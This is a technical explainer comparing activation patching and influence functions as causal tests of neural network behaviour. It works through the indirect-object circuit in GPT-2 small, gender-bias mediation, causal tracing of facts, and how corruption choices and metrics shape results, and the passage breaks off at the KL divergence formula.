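# Activation patching and influence functions: two causal tests of neural network behaviour

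## The two experiments: changing an activation and changing the training data

Activation patching and influence functions are two methods for finding what caused a neural network's output. Activation patching replaces one of the network's internal values during a run and measures how the output changes. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one training example had been given more or less weight in training, or left out. Researchers use activation patching mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Influence functions belong to training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from.

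GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing an activation can test which parts of the network carried the information that led to "Mary" in this run, while changing the training data can test which texts made the model behave this way. Someone could know every step of the internal computation without knowing which texts gave rise to it, and vice versa.

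### The task

The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task as indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt opens with a clause that mentions two people. The main clause then repeats one of them, the subject (S), who gives something to the other, the indirect object (IO). The correct next word is the indirect object. Here John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. John's name occurs twice, so the paper labels the first occurrence S1 and the second S2. The prompts were generated from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. A simple rule solves all of them: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and answer with the one left over. Finding out whether GPT-2 small does anything like this requires examining its internals, and describing those requires some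 terms.

### Inside a run

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are often whole words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a forward pass, the network processes these vectors to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. The network also contains parameters, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every prompt. Patching changes activations but not parameters. Changing the training data alters the parameters and, through them, the activations on every prompt.

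GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. The sum starts as the token's vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the residual stream at some token positions into the stream at another. An MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

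Only attention heads move information between positions, so in the example, whatever the model computes about "Mary" at the start of the sentence can reach the final "to" only through heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 heads that might carry this information. Each head adds its own term to a sum, so a researcher can replace one term and let the later layers compute from the new sum. A component is anything whose activation a researcher can read and replace in this way, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations.

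The usual score for the task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. By the definition of the softmax it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the indirect object the higher score on 99.3% of the prompts, but the average probability of the indirect object was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names. A model can rank "Mary" far above "John" and still rank a third word, such as "the", above both. This probably also explains the lower figure in a more recent paper that still uses IOI as a test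 case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

### Where the parameters come from

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "Mary" and the model gives it a probability of 0.49, the loss is about 0.71. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

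The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and can be thought of as curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. It matters for data attribution because curvature determines how far a small push shifts the minimum. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss ½h(θ − θ₀)², which has its minimum at θ₀ and curvature h. Adding a small term gθ to the loss moves the minimum by −g/h. With g = 0.1, the shift has size 0.05 if the curvature is 2 and 0.005 if it is 20. One training example pushes on the parameters in this way, while the curvature comes from the whole training set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore interpret the curvature as the "resistance" of the other examples.

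### Looking and intervening

The standard tool for studying components without changing them is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations, such as which name is the indirect object. If the probe does well, the information is present. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is only a correlation. The information may be there by coincidence, and the model's output may not depend on it.

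The counterpart for training data is to search for similar texts, but similarity is a poor guide to what training on an example did. A search would surely turn up stories in which one named person hands something to another, yet the model may not have learned the pattern from them. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at which training images helped it recognise a particular 7. A measure based on pixel overlap rated every training image of a 7 as helpful. Their influence calculation, which takes account of the loss and the curvature, showed that many of those 7s were harmful, meaning that the classifier would have done better on the test image without them.

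An intervention avoids this problem by setting one part of a system to a new value from outside, letting the rest respond as it normally would, and comparing the outcome with and without the change. The two natural times to intervene on a neural network are before training and after it.

### Changing an activation

Patching leaves the trained model's parameters unchanged. The researcher picks a second prompt that differs from the first in the feature being studied. In the example, this could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to "John". The pass on the original prompt is called the clean run, and the pass on the changed prompt is called the corrupted run. A third pass repeats one of these runs but replaces a chosen component's activation with the one from the other run. The computation before that component stays the same, and the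 model recomputes everything after it. The researcher then measures the change in the logit difference.

Patching takes little compute. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) count three forward passes for one component, one on each prompt in a pair and a third with the patch. Testing all 144 heads on the same pair takes 144 patched passes plus the first two. Patching also gives the exact effect of a particular replacement on particular prompts, because the model actually runs with the replacement in place. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a result holds for the prompts tested and does not support claims about the model's behaviour on others.

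Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using a finer version of the technique that follows a change along selected connections only. They found 26 heads, whose main groups match the rule for solving the task fairly well. Some heads detect at S2 that John's name has already occurred. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. This is the kind of answer we can hope for to the first question, but it doesn't explain why training produced these heads.

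### Changing the training data

The second experiment keeps the prompt and changes what the model learned from. Remove one text from the training set, train again by the same procedure on everything else, and run the new model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The change in the result is the leave-one-out effect of that text. The output under study, here the logit difference on this prompt, is the query. It can be the same quantity that a patching experiment measures, which makes the two easy to set side by side. Write LD(x, θ) for the logit difference on prompt x with parameters θ, a for a component's activation in the clean run, a′ for its activation in the corrupted run, and θ₋z for the parameters after retraining without text z. Then, for a patch into the clean run:

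patching effect = LD(x, θ, with a′ in place of a) − LD(x, θ)

leave-one-out effect = LD(x, θ₋z) − LD(x, θ)

θ stays fixed in the first line, while in the second every parameter may change, along with every activation that depends on them. The causal order runs from training data to parameters, from parameters and prompt to activations, and from activations to output. After training, the data affect the output only through θ. Because a patching experiment holds θ fixed, we cannot use it to learn about the data that produced θ. Retraining without a text measures the text's total effect on the query but does not identify which components transmitted that effect.

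*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that running the second experiment once for each example in a training set of n examples requires n retrainings. For a large language model, even one retraining takes a lot of compute. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. They use gradients and the Hessian to calculate how the model's behaviour on the query would change if one example's weight in the training loss changed very slightly, and then extrapolate to the effect of removing the example entirely.

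The accuracy of the extrapolation depends a great deal on the model. Koh and Liang tested it with a logistic regression on images of the ten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. The mathematics suits that kind of model, whose loss has a single minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) warn in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the estimates for neural networks have matched actual retraining poorly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. Patching measures an effect directly, while an influence score predicts the effect of retraining,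 and few people have the compute to check that prediction on a large model.

The meaning of a score's sign varies between papers. For Zhu and Cangelosi, a positive score marks a harmful example, meaning that giving it more weight raises the loss on the query. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to language processing, a positive score marks a helpful example, meaning that removing it would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

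### Origins

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001; online copy 2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through the aspirin, researchers would have to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on it. Pearl explains that an ordinary trial cannot do this, a point he credits to the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland. Researchers can learn how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug only by giving that patient the drug, and the patient then no longer counts as untreated.

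Researchers can run a neural network twice on the same input. Vig and colleagues used this to apply mediation analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". This method is now called activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among its other names.

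Influence functions are older than activation patching and come from robust statistics, the study of how sensitive an estimate is to a few odd observations. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) measured this sensitivity with what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For example, if nine measurements average 10 and a tenth is 110, the average rises to 20, and a larger outlier would raise it without limit. The median would move no further than halfway to the next measurement. Cook and Weisberg developed related results for regression in the early 1980s, and Koh and Liang applied the idea to deep learning, where the "estimate" is the whole set of a network's parameters and the "observation" is a training example. This had been difficult because second derivatives take a lot of computation and the theory assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum,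 which deep networks do not have. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation enough to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks previously studied this way had 300 million.

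## Activation patching step by step

A patching experiment starts with two prompts of the same length in tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The "John gave" and "Mary gave" prompts meet this condition, and they differ only at S2. To find out how much of the clean behaviour one component can bring back, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and record the logit difference.
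2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference there, still as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored clean one and let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the logit difference of this patched run and compare it with the other two.

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest. The corrupted run normally has a negative logit difference, because "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Researchers often put the patched result on a scale that runs from the corrupted value to the clean one:

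normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one is −1 and the patched one is 2. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean value scores 1. But the scores of different components needn't add up to 1. If one component passes its output to another, and only the later one affects the answer directly, then patching either of them fully restores the clean logit difference, and both score 1.

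Scores can also fall outside this range. If the patched logit difference in the example were −2, the score would be −0.25, and if it were 4, the score would be 1.25. A score below 0 means that the clean activation pushed the model further towards the wrong name, which happens when the component works against the right answer in the clean run too. A score above 1 can arise because the patch restores a helpful component while leaving a harmful one in its corrupted state, where it may do less harm. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues switched off two heads that lower the right name's score, along with everything outside their circuit, the average logit difference was 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits, since an analysis that finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to explain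 the whole behaviour.

The score also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. It helps to look at the three raw values as well.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, is called denoising. Noising is the reverse. The researcher runs the clean prompt, overwrites one activation with its corrupted value and measures the fraction of the behaviour lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). Suppose that noising the component from the invented example lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.5. The loss is 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%, although denoising the same component restores 75% of the behaviour. The results differ because the rest of the network starts out clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple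 Mediators*, show that denoising estimates the pure indirect effect, while noising estimates a different causal quantity, the natural indirect effect.

The clearest cases have two components, A and B, neither of which takes input from the other. In an AND mechanism, the behaviour appears only if both components have their clean values. In an OR mechanism, it appears if at least one does.

| A | B | How this state comes about | Behaviour under AND | Behaviour under OR |
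|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean run | present | present |
| corrupted | clean | noising A, or denoising B | absent | present |
| clean | corrupted | noising B, or denoising A | absent | present |
| corrupted | corrupted | corrupted run | absent | absent |

Noising A and denoising B both leave A corrupted and B clean, but the researcher compares the result with the clean run after noising and with the corrupted run after denoising. If the behaviour needs both components (AND), a run with only one clean component looks like the corrupted run, so noising either component destroys the behaviour and denoising either one restores nothing. If either component is enough (OR), such a run looks like the clean run, so denoising either component restores the behaviour and noising either one does no damage. A researcher who only noises or only denoises can therefore miss both components.

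Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. This matches the table, where each component of the AND mechanism is necessary but not sufficient, and each component of the OR mechanism is sufficient but not necessary. A component can be involved in the behaviour without being necessary for it. Noising A or B alone leaves the OR mechanism working, but noising both destroys the behaviour, so ruling out every component that is unnecessary on its own would rule out the whole mechanism.

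"Sufficient" also needs qualifying, because a component can be sufficient relative to one corrupted prompt and not another. The corrupted run still contains everything the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. If it replaces only "Nobel", denoising the same head restores the answer.

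Denoising the neuron restores the answer with either prompt because the model computed the neuron's stored value from clean versions of everything before it. The head still contributes to the answer, and noising identifies it along with the neuron and both input words. In general, a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes, and the components before it may matter just as much.

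### How patching differs from ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without steering the model toward a particular alternative answer. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.5 when a name occurs twice in the prompt and 4.5 when it doesn't. Zero ablation changes the activation from 5.5 to 0, and most of that change has nothing to do with repeated names. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which is 5 if half of them contain a repeated name. The neuron then carries no information about repetition. Patching from a prompt without a repeated name sets the activation to 4.5, so the later layers receive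 the value that indicates no repetition.

The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Every indirect object prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. They instead averaged over prompts with the same sentence templates but three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each template so that each position always had the same grammatical role. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, no actual input produces this average activation. The neuron above, for instance, is never at 5, and we can't be sure how later layers respond to a value that doesn't normally occur.

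Resample ablation avoids this by taking the replacement from a run on another real prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for noising in general. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of getting the other prompt. It can be drawn at random from the dataset ("resampling"), in which case it will differ from the original in many respects, or made by altering the original, which makes it possible to change a single fact.

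In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a component might carry the language of the sentence, the landmark, or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating the component may damage the answer in any of these cases. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so a large effect shows that the component carries information about the landmark. This patch can't detect components that have the same activation on both prompts, such as those that establish that the answer should be a place.

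### From a whole layer to a single connection

A researcher can patch large or small parts of the network. Replacing the residual stream at every position after some layer is uninformative, because it turns the rest of the run into the clean run and always scores 1, so it is more useful to replace it at one position. The Mary and John prompts differ only at S2, so a patch there before the first layer fully restores the clean run. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the stream at the final "to", so only a patch there can change it. In between, the effect moves from S2 to "to" at the layers where attention heads carry the information across.

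The prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so testing 12 layers at every position takes 168 patches. Testing each of the 144 heads at every position takes 2,016. Finer-grained tests patch single neurons or directions in activation space. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones once it is clear where to look.

Even a patch on a single neuron affects every later component that reads from it. Path patching restricts the change to what one component sends to another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two mechanisms for which this restriction matters. In the first, A affects the output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and amplifies or dampens the signal. Patching either A or B changes the output in both mechanisms, so a list of the components that matter would look the same. Patching only what A sends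 directly to C changes the output in the second mechanism but not in the first.

The sizes of the effects don't always distinguish those two mechanisms. Suppose that A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that the output is the sum of two later components, P and Q. In the straight wiring, P copies A and Q copies B. In the crossed wiring, P copies B and Q copies A. Under both wirings, noising any one of the four components lowers the output from 2 to 1, and denoising any one raises it from 0 to 1. But corrupting only the connection from A to P lowers the output to 1 in the straight wiring and leaves it at 2 in the crossed one.

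Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which takes four passes. The first two store the activations on the original prompt and on the replacement prompt. The third sets the sending head to its value from the replacement prompt, holds all other heads at their values from the original prompt, and records what the receiving component would compute. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through them, but the MLP layers are recomputed, so a "direct" path between heads can still run through an MLP. The fourth pass runs the original prompt with the receiver set to the recorded value, recomputes everything after it, and gives the logit difference.

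Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They start from a small network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Its output is

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times because there are four paths from input to output. Giving each path its own copy of the input makes it possible to change them separately:

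y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

As an invented example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The normal output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. An ordinary patch on f₀ corrupts both x₃ and x₁ and lowers the output to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Corrupting only x₃, the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁, gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Corrupting only x₁, the path from f₀ straight to the output, gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. The output falls by 8 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so most of the effect of f₀ passes through f₁.

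Researchers can then test a claim about how components connect by corrupting every path that the claim treats as unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with a well-known account of how transformers repeat earlier text. If "Nathan" has already occurred, GPT-2 continues a new "N" with "athan". On this account, a previous token head first records at "athan" that the token before it was "N". An induction head at the new "N" then finds the position with that record and copies "athan". In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the simplest version of this account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers also let the induction heads use what first-layer heads had computed from the same few tokens. Their measure averages absolute changes in the loss, so unlike the normalised score it can't exceed 100%, though it can fall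 below 0% if a hypothesis does worse than assuming that the induction heads don't matter.

### Vig and colleagues: gender bias in GPT-2

In the nurse example, Vig and colleagues found that changing "nurse" to "man" had a total effect of 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Putting a neuron's "man" value into the "nurse" run gives its indirect effect. Changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value gives the direct effect. The terms "clean" and "corrupted" fit this experiment only loosely, since neither prompt is a damaged version of the other. The same patch counts as noising or denoising depending on which prompt we call clean.

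The neuron experiment used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random parameters, so the bias came from training. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer.

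The effects of individual neurons in that model summed to 4.0, while the effect of all of them together was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other's effects. Some of the gap probably arises because bias is measured as a ratio of probabilities, and contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. For example, if 100 neurons each raised the logarithm of the ratio by 0.045, their separate effects would sum to about 4.6 and their joint effect would be about 89, even if no neuron influenced another.

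To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (implying the nurse) or "was screaming" (implying the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights, the numbers that set how much the head takes from each position. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching them all. The first six heads a greedy search picked were all in layers 4 and 5, and one of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests. In every GPT-2 model tested, the separate effects of the heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, unlike those of the neurons.

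### Wang and colleagues: the indirect object circuit

Vig and colleagues found which heads mattered. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know what each head did and where it sent its output. They took their replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Their method distinguishes three inputs to a head. The query vector at the receiving position and the key vectors at the available positions determine where the head attends, and the value vectors hold what it copies.

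Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive effects (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero). These heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' scores. The researchers speculate that this protects the model from a high loss when it is wrong.

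Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect this choice. Corrupting the paths from these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. The heads signal both which name and which position to avoid, but the model relies mostly on position. Reversing only the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while randomising only the name signal lowered it to 2.45.

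Tracing the inputs of the S-inhibition heads led back to heads that detect the repetition at S2. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after it and depend on previous token heads in earlier layers. All 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
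| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal where the first one is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Provide the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
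| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over copying if the name movers are ablated |

The evidence is weaker for some heads than for others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns than the rest of their groups, and the backup heads vary in what they do. The researchers didn't have time to check the parameters to confirm that the duplicate token and induction heads work as described.

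Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit tested the circuit as a whole. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness. However, the test left all the MLP layers in place, and the task depends on them. Ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions but explains little about how the MLPs process it at each position.

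Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the share to 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

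## How the comparison prompt and the metric change the result

Activation patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts, so its result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. It also depends on the metric, because some effects are clear under one metric but hidden under another.

### What each comparison can detect

There are several ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

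| Change | Names in order | What differs from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the giver | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Exchange the names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name but not its position |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names, and whether any name occurs twice |
| Replace only the first two names | Alice, Bob, John | The first two names, and whether any name occurs twice |
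| Add noise to the second "John" | Mary, John, (noise) | Everything the model reads from that token |

The S-inhibition heads mainly signal which position the name movers should avoid. If we exchange the names throughout, the repeated name still comes second in the opening clause, so the position signal stays the same and patching can't detect it. If we change only the giver, the repeated name comes first and the signal changes. Both corrupted prompts still repeat a name, so we need a prompt with three unrelated names to reveal a component that registers only the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names to find and confirm every relevant component, though we learn little from such a broad change about what each one does.

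To measure how much this choice matters, Zhang and Nanda denoised each head in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the giver and scored by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they replaced the first two names, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. The circuit suggests that the S-inhibition heads were missed because restoring one can direct the name movers to the right position, but the name there is now "Alice", and copying it doesn't help the model predict "Mary".

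### Causal tracing with noise

The best-known experiment with noise comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who called their method causal tracing. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used a single prompt and corrupted it by adding normally distributed noise to the embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because noise of ordinary size barely affected the answer. They then restored clean activations at one place at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

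On 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, the noise lowered this probability from an average of 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. But restoring the stream in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, also had a strong effect, which peaked at layer 15. The paper's main text gives the average gain there as 8.7 percentage points, while the appendix figures imply about 6.5.

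Meng and colleagues next restored only the outputs of MLP layers or only those of attention layers. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, this gave a gain of up to 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. They then restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. The early layers lost their effect, but kept it when the attention outputs were held instead. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They later edited facts in these layers, but whether tracing predicts where an edit will work is a separate question.

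### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with token replacement, which uses real prompts as the corruption. They built 145 pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with the same number of tokens in each prompt. When they restored five MLP layers at a time, the peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but hardly visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

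Token replacement can also give the sharper result. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did. On multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Another task used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. Replacing "45" with "01" picked out four heads that earlier studies had found with more thorough methods. Noise gave scattered results and a largely different set of heads.

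Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. Replacing the giver's name with the other name reversed the two names' roles, and the heads attended to the new indirect object in the same way. Under noise, they divided their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and the first mention of the subject (0.21). Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the clean logit difference, compared with 1.04 after token replacement. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the peak in the factual experiment is an illusion, but their results make it risky to conclude from noise alone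 that a fact depends on a narrow range of layers.

The kind of corruption also matters in newer, quite different models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They corrupted the instructions in five ways, including synonyms, reversed directions and an empty instruction. In one of the models, GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers, while an empty instruction had the largest in the late layers. These results come from a fast approximation to patching, which closely matched real patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in the other model.

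### One layer or several

Restoring several layers together raises a further problem for the factual experiment. If each layer contributed separately, the effect of restoring five layers at once would equal the sum of their individual effects. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with the settings Meng and colleagues had used, noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. The peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the sum of their individual effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

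There are two likely reasons. When only one layer is restored, its neighbours can still add corrupted information, which restoring all of them prevents. The layers may also jointly do something that none of them can do alone, like the components of the AND mechanism. A large joint effect is therefore evidence about the whole group of layers. It doesn't show that the layer at the centre matters most, even though plots of the results usually peak there.

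### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The simplest metric is the probability of the right answer. When denoising, the patching effect is the probability of "Mary" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. But the same change in the logits can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising the logit of "Mary" by 2 while the other logits stay fixed increases its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%.

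Probability can also miss components that push towards the wrong answer. Negative name mover 11.10 lowers the score of "Mary" in the clean run, so putting its clean activation into the corrupted run should lower the probability of "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed only the giver, however, this probability started at 3%, so the patch couldn't lower it by more than 3 points. A head needed a drop of about 2.7 points to count as detected, and head 11.10 caused a drop of only 2.2. With three unrelated names, the probability started at only 0.05%, and the metric missed both negative name movers. The logit difference revealed both heads in each case because it has no lower limit.

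The evidence that facts depend on the last token of the subject was also stronger with probability than with logit difference. With token replacement, the total effect of the MLP layers at that token was 4.33 times their effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

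The logit difference can rise even when the logit of the right answer does not. In an invented example, "Mary" has a logit of 10 and "John" 13 in the corrupted run, a difference of −3, and the clean difference is 3. If a patch disrupts the model and lowers "John" to 11, the difference rises to −1. The normalised score is then 2 / 6, or about 0.33, although the logit for "Mary" has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular risk in denoising, since the corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer and almost any damage will weaken it. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem.

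KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole output with that of the clean run. For a run that gives each token t the probability p(t), it is

KL = Σ p_clean(t) × ln [ p_clean(t) / p(t) ]

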